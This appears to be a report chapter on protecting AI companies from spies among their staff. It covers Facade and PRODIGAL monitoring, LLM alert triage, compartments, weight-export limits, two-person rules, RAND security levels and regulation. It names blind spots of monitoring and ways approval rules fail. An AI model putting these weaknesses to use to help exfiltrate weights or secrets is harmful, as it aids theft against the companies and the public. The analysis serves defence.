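User activity monitoring means recording and analysing what employees do on an organisation's systems. A program on each computer typically logs when someone signs in, which files they open or copy, what they print, which websites they visit, and whom they email or message. One commercial tool, SureView, recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day at a company of 5,500 people, according to *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by the computer scientists Senator, Goldberg and colleagues. Document stores and databases keep their own logs. Door readers record where a badge is used, but its owner may be elsewhere, as Ding was.

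Analysts cannot read five million records a day, so they summarise them as measures of each person's activity. Senator and colleagues calculated more than 100 measures per person, including the number of print jobs, the number of different computers used, and the share of file activity that involved removable drives.

### Rules and models of normal behaviour

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever someone takes a specified action, such as opening files from a project they have left. Rules are easy to explain and accurate for behaviour the security team has foreseen. But no team can write rules for everything, because internal systems, access rights and thieves' methods keep changing, as Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade*.

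The alternative is a statistical model that learns what is normal and ranks departures from it. It can compare a person's day with her own past, with everyone else's day, or with that of her close colleagues. The propulsion engineer's printing of 200 pages late one evening might be unusual for her but normal for a team preparing for a design review. Senator and colleagues got their best results by comparing each day with the same person's other days.

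Many of these models rely on counts, so they flag an employee who takes a lot of files. They may miss one who opens a single chip plan, which could be worth more than ten thousand routine files.

### How Google's Facade works

Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade to find individual accesses that are unusual for the person who made them. Facade uses records of documents opened, database tables queried, and requests to internal websites and services. It represents each document by the people who have opened it before, giving more weight to frequent readers, and does not use the document's contents.

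Each employee is represented by her type of job, her length of service and the people she works with. These include people she meets, those whose code she reviews or who review hers, and those who share her manager or budget. Small meetings count for more than large ones, and private meetings do not count.

Two neural networks turn these descriptions into lists of numbers, one for the document and one for the employee. The distance between the two lists is the anomaly score. A large distance means the document is unusual for that employee to open.

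Facade learns this without examples of spies. The engineers treat a year of past accesses as innocent and create artificial anomalies by shuffling which employee opened which file. If Alice, a chip designer, opened a circuit plan and Bob, who sells advertising, opened a sales forecast, they pair Alice with the forecast and Bob with the plan. They make ten such mismatches for every real access, then train the networks to put real pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart. Some mismatches are plausible, since teammates could easily have opened each other's files, but these errors stop mattering with enough data.

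Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the ranking follows a ratio called lift:

P(a | c) / P(a)

Here *a* is the opening of a particular document and *c* is the employee's working situation. Suppose the circuit plan accounts for one in 100,000 of all document openings at the company, one in 1,000 of those by chip designers, and one in 10 million of those by advertising staff. The lift is then 100 for Alice, who designs chips, and 0.01 for Bob, who works in advertising. A low lift is suspicious, so neither opening a rarely used document nor having an unusual job is suspicious in itself.

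Two further steps reduce the number of alerts. The system discards an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues made similar ones at about the same time, because a new project usually explains it. It then combines each person's unusual accesses over seven days into one score, without letting near-identical actions inflate it. Analysts start with the people who have the highest scores.

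### How Google tested Facade

Fifteen Google employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks playing attackers under supervision. They chose among four targets: a media-sharing platform, a hardware product, security research, and AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used their own accounts and took nothing out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 of the events recorded for more than 100,000 staff to these attacks.

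The best-known result, a false-positive rate "as low as 0.0003%", applies only to the most conspicuous of the 980 events. Google logs about 10 billion accesses a year after removing duplicates, so analysts would have to check about 80 a day to catch that one event. Checking one access in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day, would have exposed attacks on three of the four targets, but Kantchelian and colleagues considered this too expensive.

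Ranking people worked much better. With ten investigations a day, analysts would have reached three or four of the 15 volunteer attackers and missed the rest. Ten people a day is less than one in 10,000 of Google's workforce, hence the claim that Facade detects attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent. The calculation assumes that analysts always recognise an attack when they investigate the attacker.

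The exercise also favoured Facade because Google told the volunteers to seek information outside their normal work, which is what the system is designed to detect. A foreign state may instead recruit an engineer because of the project she already works on. Kantchelian and colleagues report that in real use, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected within weeks of its launch, but they don't say whether a foreign state was behind any of them.

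### How much work does an error rate create?

Suppose a company monitors 5,000 staff for 250 working days a year, or 1,250,000 person-days. At one false alert per 10,000 person-days, its security team must deal with 125 false alerts a year. The table shows how the work grows with the error rate if each alert takes four hours to resolve and an analyst works 2,000 hours a year.

| False alerts | Per year | Per working day | Analysts needed |
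|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 person-days | 125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 per 1,000 person-days | 1,250 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 per 100 person-days | 12,500 | 50 | 25 |

The lowest rate is manageable, but only about 1 per cent of the alerts would concern a spy if the company had five spies and caught a quarter of them in a year, roughly Facade's success rate with the volunteers. Monitoring has the same base-rate problem as vetting because spies are so rare. If the false alerts fell at random, about one loyal employee in five would come under investigation at least once in ten years.

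An error rate is hard to interpret unless the supplier says whether it applies to people or to actions. At a company that records 1,000 actions per person per day for 5,000 employees, a system that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 would produce 500 false alerts a day. A supplier could describe that system as 99.99 per cent accurate, and could use the same figure for a system that wrongly flags one person in 10,000.

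Attacks are harder to detect in larger organisations, because analysts have more innocent activity to sort through for each attack. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a technology company modelled on Google and allowed its analysts ten false alerts a day. One of the better detection systems found 62 per cent of attacks within that limit. When the company's staff and traffic grew tenfold, the figure fell to 32 per cent.

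### PRODIGAL's tests on a real company

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a prototype called PRODIGAL, which researchers tested on SureView monitoring records from a 5,500-person company whose name is secret. A separate team led by Carnegie Mellon University added traces of fictional attacks to real employees' records, using a method that Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. The PRODIGAL researchers learned which records contained the attacks only after they had produced their rankings.

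*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, describes a 16-month test with 54 inserted attacks of 28 kinds. PRODIGAL ran dozens of detectors. Some examined one kind of activity, such as file copying, while others looked for any unusual day. A few targeted a particular plot, such as an employee recruiting colleagues to steal a product. No detector was best every month, so the researchers combined a varied selection into one ranking. This usually beat even the detectors they had built for the specific type of attack.

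Its average accuracy was 0.85 on the scale used earlier for the polygraph, meaning that a randomly chosen attack day had an 85% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen ordinary day. But each month had about 150,000 person-days, so on average about 22,500 ordinary days would rank above an attack day.

An analyst doesn't need to find every attack day, though, because one good lead can expose the rest. In October 2012 the Carnegie Mellon team inserted two plots, each with three employees stealing files to start a rival company. Malicious actions made up only about half a per cent of what the plotters did that month. PRODIGAL's best detector ranked a day from one plot 13th and a day from the other 17th, so an analyst who checked the first 17 cases would have had a lead on both.

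The overall accuracy figure does not always reflect this kind of success. That same month, one detector scored 0.979 but ranked only two attack days in its top 50. Another, built to find the leader of such a plot, scored 0.789 but ranked six there. A company choosing a product should therefore ask how many attacks appear among the cases its analysts have time to check.

PRODIGAL's results are more convincing than most because the ordinary activity came from real employees. But the attacks were simulated, and each lasted no more than a month, whereas Ding copied files for almost a year. Nobody knew whether any of the real employees were also stealing, so Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the true false-alarm rate.

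### Why high scores on the CERT data say little

Few academics can obtain a company's real records, so most published results rest on synthetic data from CERT, Carnegie Mellon's computer security centre. CERT and the company ExactData made the data for the same DARPA programme. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes a program that invents employees with friends, managers, personalities and varying job satisfaction, then generates 500 days of their log-ins, emails, web visits and file copying. An unhappy employee, for example, starts arriving late.

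The designers then add a few attacks. In one, an employee whose colleagues have been laid off uploads company documents to Dropbox for his own gain. In a later version of the data, none of the five types of attack involves a foreign intelligence service or an employee acting under threat.

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data to copy, so their choice of settings was "largely ad hoc", and their synthetic data was much tidier than real records. They warn that such data can be used to test whether software finds a given pattern, but not whether real insiders follow it. A detector with an excellent score may have learned only the designers' assumptions about how a disgruntled thief behaves.

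Many researchers use an easy version of the CERT dataset. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used a version with 70 insiders among 1,000 employees. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version, with 5 insiders among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble".

The table shows how large the effect can be for a hypothetical detector that catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent employees. The last row gives the detector's F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of insiders caught (R) with the share of flagged people who are insiders (P), as 2PR / (P + R).

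| | 70 insiders among 1,000 | 5 insiders among 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders flagged, on average | 63 | 4.5 |
| Innocent people flagged, on average | 9 | 40 |
| Share of flagged who are insiders | 87% | 10% |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but a paper that reported only the first column would make it look ready for use. Jurišić and Tomičić add that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must check to find an insider.

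Detectors also score lower on more varied synthetic data. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on a newer collection called ChimeraLog, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data, according to the ChimeraLog developers' page, *Dataset and Source Code*. The spies in ChimeraLog are simulated, so the 0.83 does not measure how well detectors find real ones.

### Can language models sort the alerts?

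Most security alerts are false alarms, and first-line analysts spend their time deciding which to close and which to pass on. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is one of several recent studies of whether language models can take over this triage. A model can read the records behind an alert in seconds, so organisations could use detectors that raise more false alarms.

In Canale's simulated company, which faced both outside attackers and rogue employees, language models closed about 90 per cent of the false alerts they were given. But they also closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. An insider threat team would gain little from having fewer alerts to review if those alerts missed a third of the spies.

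Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. The most serious alerts went straight to human analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90 per cent confident. With Google's Gemini 4 and a better detector supplying the alerts, false alerts fell from about 18 a day to 6. The model dismissed none of the detected attacks in three simulated runs, but dismissed four in three further runs.

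The detectors remained the bigger weakness. The complete system found about 60 per cent of all attacks, but only 17 per cent of attacks of types its designers had held back during tuning. On real log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the planted intruders only once while staying within the limit of ten false alerts a day.

Other results are harder to apply to spies. The security company CrowdStrike trained a model on real alerts labelled by people, and the model judged 82.6 per cent of test cases correctly, according to *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026). Those alerts concerned threats to Windows computers in general. The accuracy figure also does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, and missed attacks matter far more here.

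*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested language models specifically on insider threats, using CERT data. One model listed the warning signs in each short sequence of an employee's actions, and a second judged whether the sequence looked malicious. The best version beat an earlier language-model system by 11 points on the F1 score. But all the samples came from the 99 employees who carried out attacks, and 46 per cent of the samples contained malicious activity. The test therefore measured how well the models could pick out malicious activity by known attackers, which is much easier than finding an attacker among 2,000 colleagues.

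For now, language models seem most useful for gathering the evidence behind an alert and suggesting what to check first. A company that lets a model close alerts should regularly have people reopen a sample of the closed ones.

### What monitoring cannot see

Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses sensitive files directly related to their work, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Ding fits that description well. Facade had been running for about four years when he began copying files, but there is no public account of whether it ever flagged him.

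Monitoring also misses knowledge that people carry in their heads and channels outside company systems, such as a personal computer at home or a recording device in a meeting room. To reduce this exposure, leading AI companies require staff to wipe whiteboards and use privacy screens on public transport, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026).

A compelled employee may be the hardest to detect. She receives the threat outside work, and if the intelligence officer asks for something from her own project, opening it will look like a normal part of her job.

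### Tips and physical searches

Colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, such as a second job or a sudden fear of travelling home. A tip exposed Ding after a year of transfer logs had not. But tips are often wrong, because people resent rivals and may be quicker to suspect a foreign colleague. A team should therefore check a tip quietly before acting on it.

A tip makes the logs far more useful because it narrows the search to people who are more likely to be guilty. Suppose a search of someone's records had the same error rates as the imaginary vetting test described earlier. If the company searched everyone, only about 7 per cent of the people flagged would be guilty. If it searched only employees named in credible tips, and one in 20 of them was a thief, the figure would be about 81 per cent.

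Companies use physical sweeps to find hidden microphones and cameras. The search team at OpenAI found the device behind the television without first suspecting anyone, and a sweep works equally well whether a researcher, a cleaner or a visitor left the device. A sweep can find only what is in the searched rooms at the time, so companies have to repeat sweeps and concentrate on the rooms where people discuss the most valuable secrets. If a sweep finds a device, records of who entered or booked the room can help identify a suspect.

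## How can access be arranged so that one employee cannot take the secret?

Nobody can bribe or force an employee to hand over a secret she cannot reach. Vetting and monitoring depend on identifying a few dangerous people among thousands of loyal ones, but limiting access works even if the company never learns who they are. This works better for model weights than for algorithmic insights, because researchers have to know the ideas they work on.

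### Least access

Under a rule of least access, each employee can open only what their current job requires. Google fell short of this rule if Ding's lawyers were right about how many employees could open the files he took. If only a few hundred could have opened them, a recruiter would have had far fewer people worth approaching, though Ding might still have been one of them.

People also accumulate access as they move between teams. The propulsion engineer could print pages from her old project only because nobody had removed her access to it. For powerful administrator accounts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend permissions that are tied to a stated task and expire automatically. An administrator working for a foreign state would then have to give a reason each time they wanted access, instead of having permanent access to everything.

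AI tools can undo these limits. A coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may show an employee parts of it that she has no permission to open. The assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

When an employee leaves, the company should close their accounts and recover their devices at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want departing employees to confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data, and to be reminded which duties of secrecy continue. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. But removing access promptly does not protect files that an employee copied before resigning, as Ding did, or information the employee remembers.

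### Dividing the secret into compartments

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only the part they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary AI company whose training team has found a recipe for building models with much less computing power. A researcher on the separate team that chooses the training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. How she finds out depends on the company's security level on RAND's scale from 1 to 5.

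With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the employee downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, each team's work has a codeword, and someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

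At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and the employee's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule.

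From level 2 upwards, the employee still gets what she needs for her work, but a foreign state that recruited her would get only the summary. Hiding the names of the training team also helps, because an intelligence officer who learned that she could not reach the recipe might otherwise ask her who could.

Compartments limit the loss from one employee to what that employee's team knows, provided that few people belong to several compartments. A member of the training team could still give away the training recipe. A research director who sees everything would be a better target than anyone below him. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

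### Using the weights without being able to copy them

Most researchers need to run a model but do not need a copy of it. A hardened interface is software that lets them run the model without giving them a copy. In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) proposes several versions. The simplest accepts text and returns the model's answer. Researchers who train the model further need one that also accepts data and corrections but never outputs the weights. The security team must review every function the interface offers, because a function that reveals a tiny part of the weights at a time could eventually reveal them all.

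Some researchers need to run their own code. RAND suggests letting them do so on a server that restricts how much data can leave, or in a closed room on a computer with no outside connections. In the room they can do whatever they like with the weights but cannot carry a storage device in or out.

The people who maintain the servers may be able to bypass the interface. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, although it was not ready for production in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that chip makers still do not claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

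### Limits on outgoing data

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the server carries one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. Security staff would have that long to notice a transfer that almost nobody's job requires.

A limit on transfer speed that still lets people work cannot stop someone from sending out an algorithmic insight. A page describing one is about three kilobytes and would pass through the same connection in three-thousandths of a second. Under a much stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, the model weights would take about 570 years to send, but the page would take only 27 seconds.

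A thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy of the weights. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is a tenth of the full size or less, which cuts the 23 days to about two. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a tenth of the weights would still take 57 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. A single thief would need 167 years to take the full two terabytes. But if all 50 accounts were used to their limit, they would take out 600 gigabytes a year, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

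The experts disagreed sharply about limits on how much data can leave. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports such limits where a small research group uses the weights. The case is less clear for a public service that answers millions of customers, since it has to send out a very large amount of data anyway.

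An insider who administers the limit might be able to change it. RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit from level 4 up, so that nobody can lift it by editing a setting.

### Isolated networks and rooms

Thiergart and colleagues propose disconnecting a company's most sensitive research network from the internet and keeping the model weights in a smaller "enclave" inside it. Only code that staff have tested and signed could run in the enclave, and nobody could write and run new code there. Each enclave would occupy a single site. Staff would have to use encrypted storage devices to move any data too large for its low-bandwidth connection.

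This stops an employee from sending the weights to an outside account and a hacker with her stolen password from logging in from abroad. The employee could still carry something out of the building, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would make staff leave their phones outside secure areas at level 4, and would search people as they leave.

Conversations also need protection. The rooms that Thiergart and colleagues specify have soundproofed walls, no wireless equipment, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.

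Cybersecurity experts doubted that precautions such as soundproof walls were worth the money, but most intelligence experts considered them essential against states. The recording device found at OpenAI somewhat supports the second view, because whoever planted it wanted to hear what executives were saying. Soundproof walls would not have stopped a recorder already in the room, though searching bags at the entrance might have found it.

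### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a sensitive action, such as copying model weights. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help a foreign state, either willingly or under threat. If the two approvers are independent, the chance that both would help is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

That figure is for one particular pair. A thief who can choose his partner has more chances to find a willing one, so the risk rises with the number of people authorised. The table uses the same rate of one in 1,000 and assumes that people are compromised independently.

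| People authorised | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.0045% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |

With 50 authorised people, the two-person rule cuts the risk of a successful theft from about one in 20 to one in 840. Reducing the list to ten people cuts the risk of a compromised pair by a further factor of more than 25. The rule gives much weaker protection with 500 people, because there are so many possible pairs. This supports the experts who told RAND that at most a few dozen people should have access to weights. Others thought such a drastic reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

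Real approvers are not independent. The chance that a theft gets through is the chance that one person is compromised, multiplied by the chance that the other then goes along with it. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that both chances are one in 1,000, but the second may be far higher in practice.

Habit is probably the most common reason that second approval fails. Someone who approves 40 harmless requests a day soon stops reading them. If she approves nine in ten without looking, a compromised colleague has a 90 per cent chance of success. The overall risk is then about nine in 10,000, which is hardly better than with no second approver.

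Rank can have the same effect. A junior engineer may feel unable to refuse when her director asks her to approve an urgent transfer at six in the evening, even if the reason sounds odd.

Recruitment of both approvers is rarer but harder to prevent. A recruit can introduce an intelligence officer to his colleagues, and friends or relatives brought in many of the American spies in Herbig's study. If an approver has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised, and then a one in 20 chance of bringing in the other, the risk is one in 20,000. That is 50 times the one in a million risk if the two were compromised independently. Two colleagues from the same city may also both have parents whom the same police force could put under pressure.

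Official US guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. A company could go further by having software pick the approver at random from a different team, outside the requester's chain of command. It should also require this approval only for a few important actions, so that each request is unusual enough to get proper attention.

The rule also lets an employee under threat truthfully say that she cannot copy the weights alone. An intelligence officer may then press her to recruit a colleague, but that colleague might report her and expose the whole operation.

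### RAND's levels for weights and insights

RAND has combined measures like these into two frameworks, one for weights and one for insights. Both match five levels of defence to five classes of attacker. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state that devotes 1,000 people and $1 billion to one operation. Each level of defence includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table gives the main measures against insiders at the top three levels.

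| Level | Attackers it should stop | For weights (2024) | For insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders; up to ten professionals and $1 million | Insider threat programme, hardened interfaces, approval by several people | Screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies; about 100 people and $10 million | Advanced insider threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, hardware limits on output | Approval of foreign travel, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays and job rotation, searches on leaving, remote work only from approved sites |
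| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states; about 1,000 people and $1 billion | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection for executives and key staff | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, tighter travel limits, possibly living quarters on site |

Employers can use compulsory holidays as a security measure. Someone else does the job for a fortnight and may notice transfers or permissions that the absent employee has been hiding.

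Level 3 is the lowest level that RAND designed to stop insiders, but it may not stop one working for a state. RAND assumes the insider has good access but far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. An engineer directed by a foreign intelligence service can draw on that service's resources, so a company worried about this threat should consider level 4 or 5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could get insights. They took 38 from the work on weights and added six, including elicitation, former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Seven of the 44 target people directly: bribery or persuasion, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the whole company, elicitation, and exploiting former staff.

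The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. This is more plausible for some routes than others. An amateur with $1,000 can buy a former employee a few drinks, but he can hardly train a student for years and place her in a laboratory. Of the 20 experts, three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the group was probably better at thinking of ways to steal secrets than at estimating how much the defences would hinder researchers.

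### Five tiers of staff

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, publishes the SL5 standard, an attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. The first draft, dated March 2026, sorts every job into one of five sensitivity tiers according to the holder's access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Tier | What the company asks of the employee |
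|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring, with periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| 3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval; the company interviews her and her referees |
| 5 | Also follows special rules for custodians of the weights, under intensive monitoring, and accepts restrictions after leaving |

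The company would vet tier 1 staff again every 18 months and tier 5 staff every 13. Only tier 5 staff could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Any joint approval involving weights would have to include at least one tier 5 custodian.

Because the tiers depend on access to models and infrastructure, a company would have to make sure that a researcher with valuable ideas but no access to weights did not end up in a low tier. In tier 2, she would have no duty to report a foreign official's interest in her, and perhaps no training in how to do so.

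Staff in all five tiers would also fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. This seems excessive for people with only basic access, and storing the answers creates another risk. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background records on more than 21 million people. A company's records of its employees' debts and foreign relatives, kept in one place, would be very useful to a foreign recruiter.

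### Special access programmes

The US government has long used special access programmes to hide some new weapons and intelligence methods from most of its own cleared staff. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, only a few senior officials can create a programme. They must normally find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its level of classification are not enough. The order also requires them to keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

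Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can join such a programme only if she needs the information for her work, receives approval from the programme, and signs an agreement specific to it. Codewords conceal the subject of many programmes, and the government does not acknowledge that some of them exist. RAND's compartments for AI companies, with their codewords, access lists and separate agreements, closely resemble this system.

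An AI company would find the system harder to run than a defence programme does. Defence programmes can choose staff who already hold clearances, and anyone who leaks their secrets may face prosecution for disclosing national defence information. These programmes also have one customer and often take a decade to produce anything. An AI company employs many foreigners, relies mostly on trade-secret law, and has to release products every few months to people who will study them closely.

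Secrecy has hurt defence projects too. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that was overweight and late. The two contractors argued in court for two decades that the government had withheld stealth knowledge gained in earlier secret programmes, which they needed to build the aircraft. The government disputed this, and the Supreme Court concluded in 2011 that judges could not settle the question without exposing military secrets. In an AI company with strict compartments, one team could easily struggle with a problem that another had already solved.

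### The cost to research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little inconvenience. Level 3 would slow work noticeably, though defence contractors and other regulated firms already follow similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, researchers could not work from home or discuss their ideas outside approved rooms, and the company could not relax the rules even when a critical system failed.

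Isolation could also restrict how companies train models. Some training runs might use computers at several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may become impossible or need quite different methods if staff must carry that data between enclaves on storage devices.

Neither RAND study measured the delay, but even a moderate one would matter. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and new security rules slow its research by 25%, the rival catches up in two years without stealing anything. A theft could end the lead much sooner, so the rules are worth the delay if a serious theft is likely within those two years and the rules would probably prevent it.

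The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted that the threat was real. Opinions ranged more widely in the earlier study of weights. Some experts told RAND that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

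Companies can reduce the burden of the strictest rules by applying them to only a few secrets. Model weights suit this approach because 20 custodians can work behind two locked doors while everyone else uses an interface. A company could protect a few exceptional insights the same way while they remain valuable. Protecting every useful trick at level 5 would slow down hundreds of people to guard ideas that competitors might discover on their own within weeks.

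### Do levels 4 and 5 need government help?

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 for its weights, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a slightly more cautious claim about insights, that some measures at levels 4 and 5 "might not be achievable" without the government. They advise companies that may want those levels to explore partnerships early.

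The SL5 Task Force has not settled whether private vetting is good enough. Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the closest a private company can get to government clearances. If private vetting is not enough, the possible remedies they see are new legal powers, arrangements for sharing information, and classified contracts, which would let companies use the clearance system.

Companies can build much of level 4 on their own by buying shielded rooms, limiting outgoing data and writing a two-person rule. But only a government is likely to know that a job applicant has met an intelligence officer abroad, or that a foreign service has begun asking about a particular research team. Getting such warnings about the few people who could copy the weights would justify a good deal of paperwork.

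Requiring government clearances for everyone who knows a valuable insight would be much more disruptive. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage limiting some insights to people cleared by a single country, such as "cleared U.S. persons", with no routine sharing with foreign staff. A company that applied this limit widely would lose many of the researchers who produce its insights.

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, best practice at AI companies falls short of security level 5, and companies will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research. The group wants American companies to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Secure buildings, specialised chips and a supply of vetted staff can each take years, so a company would have to start paying for them long before it knew whether it would need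 them.

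## What must defence contractors and AI companies do, and what do they do?

A cleared contractor (a private company that the US government has approved to hold classified information) must run an insider threat programme and let government inspectors examine it. No federal law requires this of AI companies that do no classified work. The European Union and California ask for some protection of model weights, and the largest AI companies have been hiring former intelligence officers, but each AI company still largely decides for itself how to guard against spies among its staff.

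### What a cleared contractor must do

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out contractors' duties. It holds them to the standards that agencies adopted under Executive Order 13587. Contractors have had to run insider threat programmes since 2016. DCSA's *Insider Threat* traces the requirement to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which a contractor's employee with a security clearance killed 12 people.

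Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the senior manager of a cleared site remains accountable for its insider threat programme and cannot delegate that responsibility. The manager appoints a cleared employee, normally an American citizen, to run the programme, which must collect and combine information that could point to a dangerous insider. Contractors must also monitor users on every classified computer system, according to *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for companies it oversees.

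Before employees first see classified information, and every year afterwards, they learn how foreign services recruit insiders. The contractor inspects its own security, including the insider threat programme, at least once a year and writes a report. The senior manager then certifies to the government that the inspection took place, that the company has corrected any problems and that management supports the programme.

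### What a contractor must report

Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a contractor must promptly write to the nearest FBI office about any "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at its sites, and send a copy to the agency that oversees it. When Google found in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded files while in China, its investigator was free to accept his explanation and close the case. If the files had been classified and Google a defence contractor, it would have had to open an inquiry at once and tell the government if the inquiry confirmed a leak or suspected leak.

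Contractors also report adverse information about cleared employees, though not rumours. They report suspicious contacts separately, including attempts to draw information out of an employee and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is targeting her. This helps an employee under threat. If officials question an engineer's brother, her employer can report the approach without accusing her of anything. But if she then asks to give up her access to classified work, the contractor has to report that too, along with her reason.

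A line of court cases that began in 1967 may also protect a contractor from a defamation claim over a report that the rule requires. An AI company that reports an employee voluntarily cannot rely on those cases in the same way, though it may have other defences.

### Inspections and penalties

DCSA inspects the Pentagon's contractors and has checked their insider threat programmes since December 2016. Other agencies oversee their own contractors, and eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* makes these agencies responsible for ensuring that their contractors have programmes. The overseeing agency decides how often to visit and can arrive unannounced.

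The main penalty is the loss of government work. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the agency can suspend a contractor's approval, which stops the contractor from bidding for new classified contracts. The contractor can continue existing ones if the government customer agrees. If the contractor cannot or will not protect classified information, the agency can revoke the approval, and the contractor must return the material or dispose of it as instructed.

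Part 117 protects only classified information. An AI company that accepted a classified project would have to guard that project under the rule, but not its own unclassified model weights.

### What the law asks of AI companies

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to plan for insider threats as well as outside attackers. They carry out background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model weights, and train staff about insider threats. They may instead use other measures that achieve the same aims. Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

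California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum security standard, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the California model.

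The table compares these rules with a contractor's duties.

| | Cleared contractor, for classified information | Signatory of the EU code | Large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Government clearance for everyone with access | Background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights | None specified |
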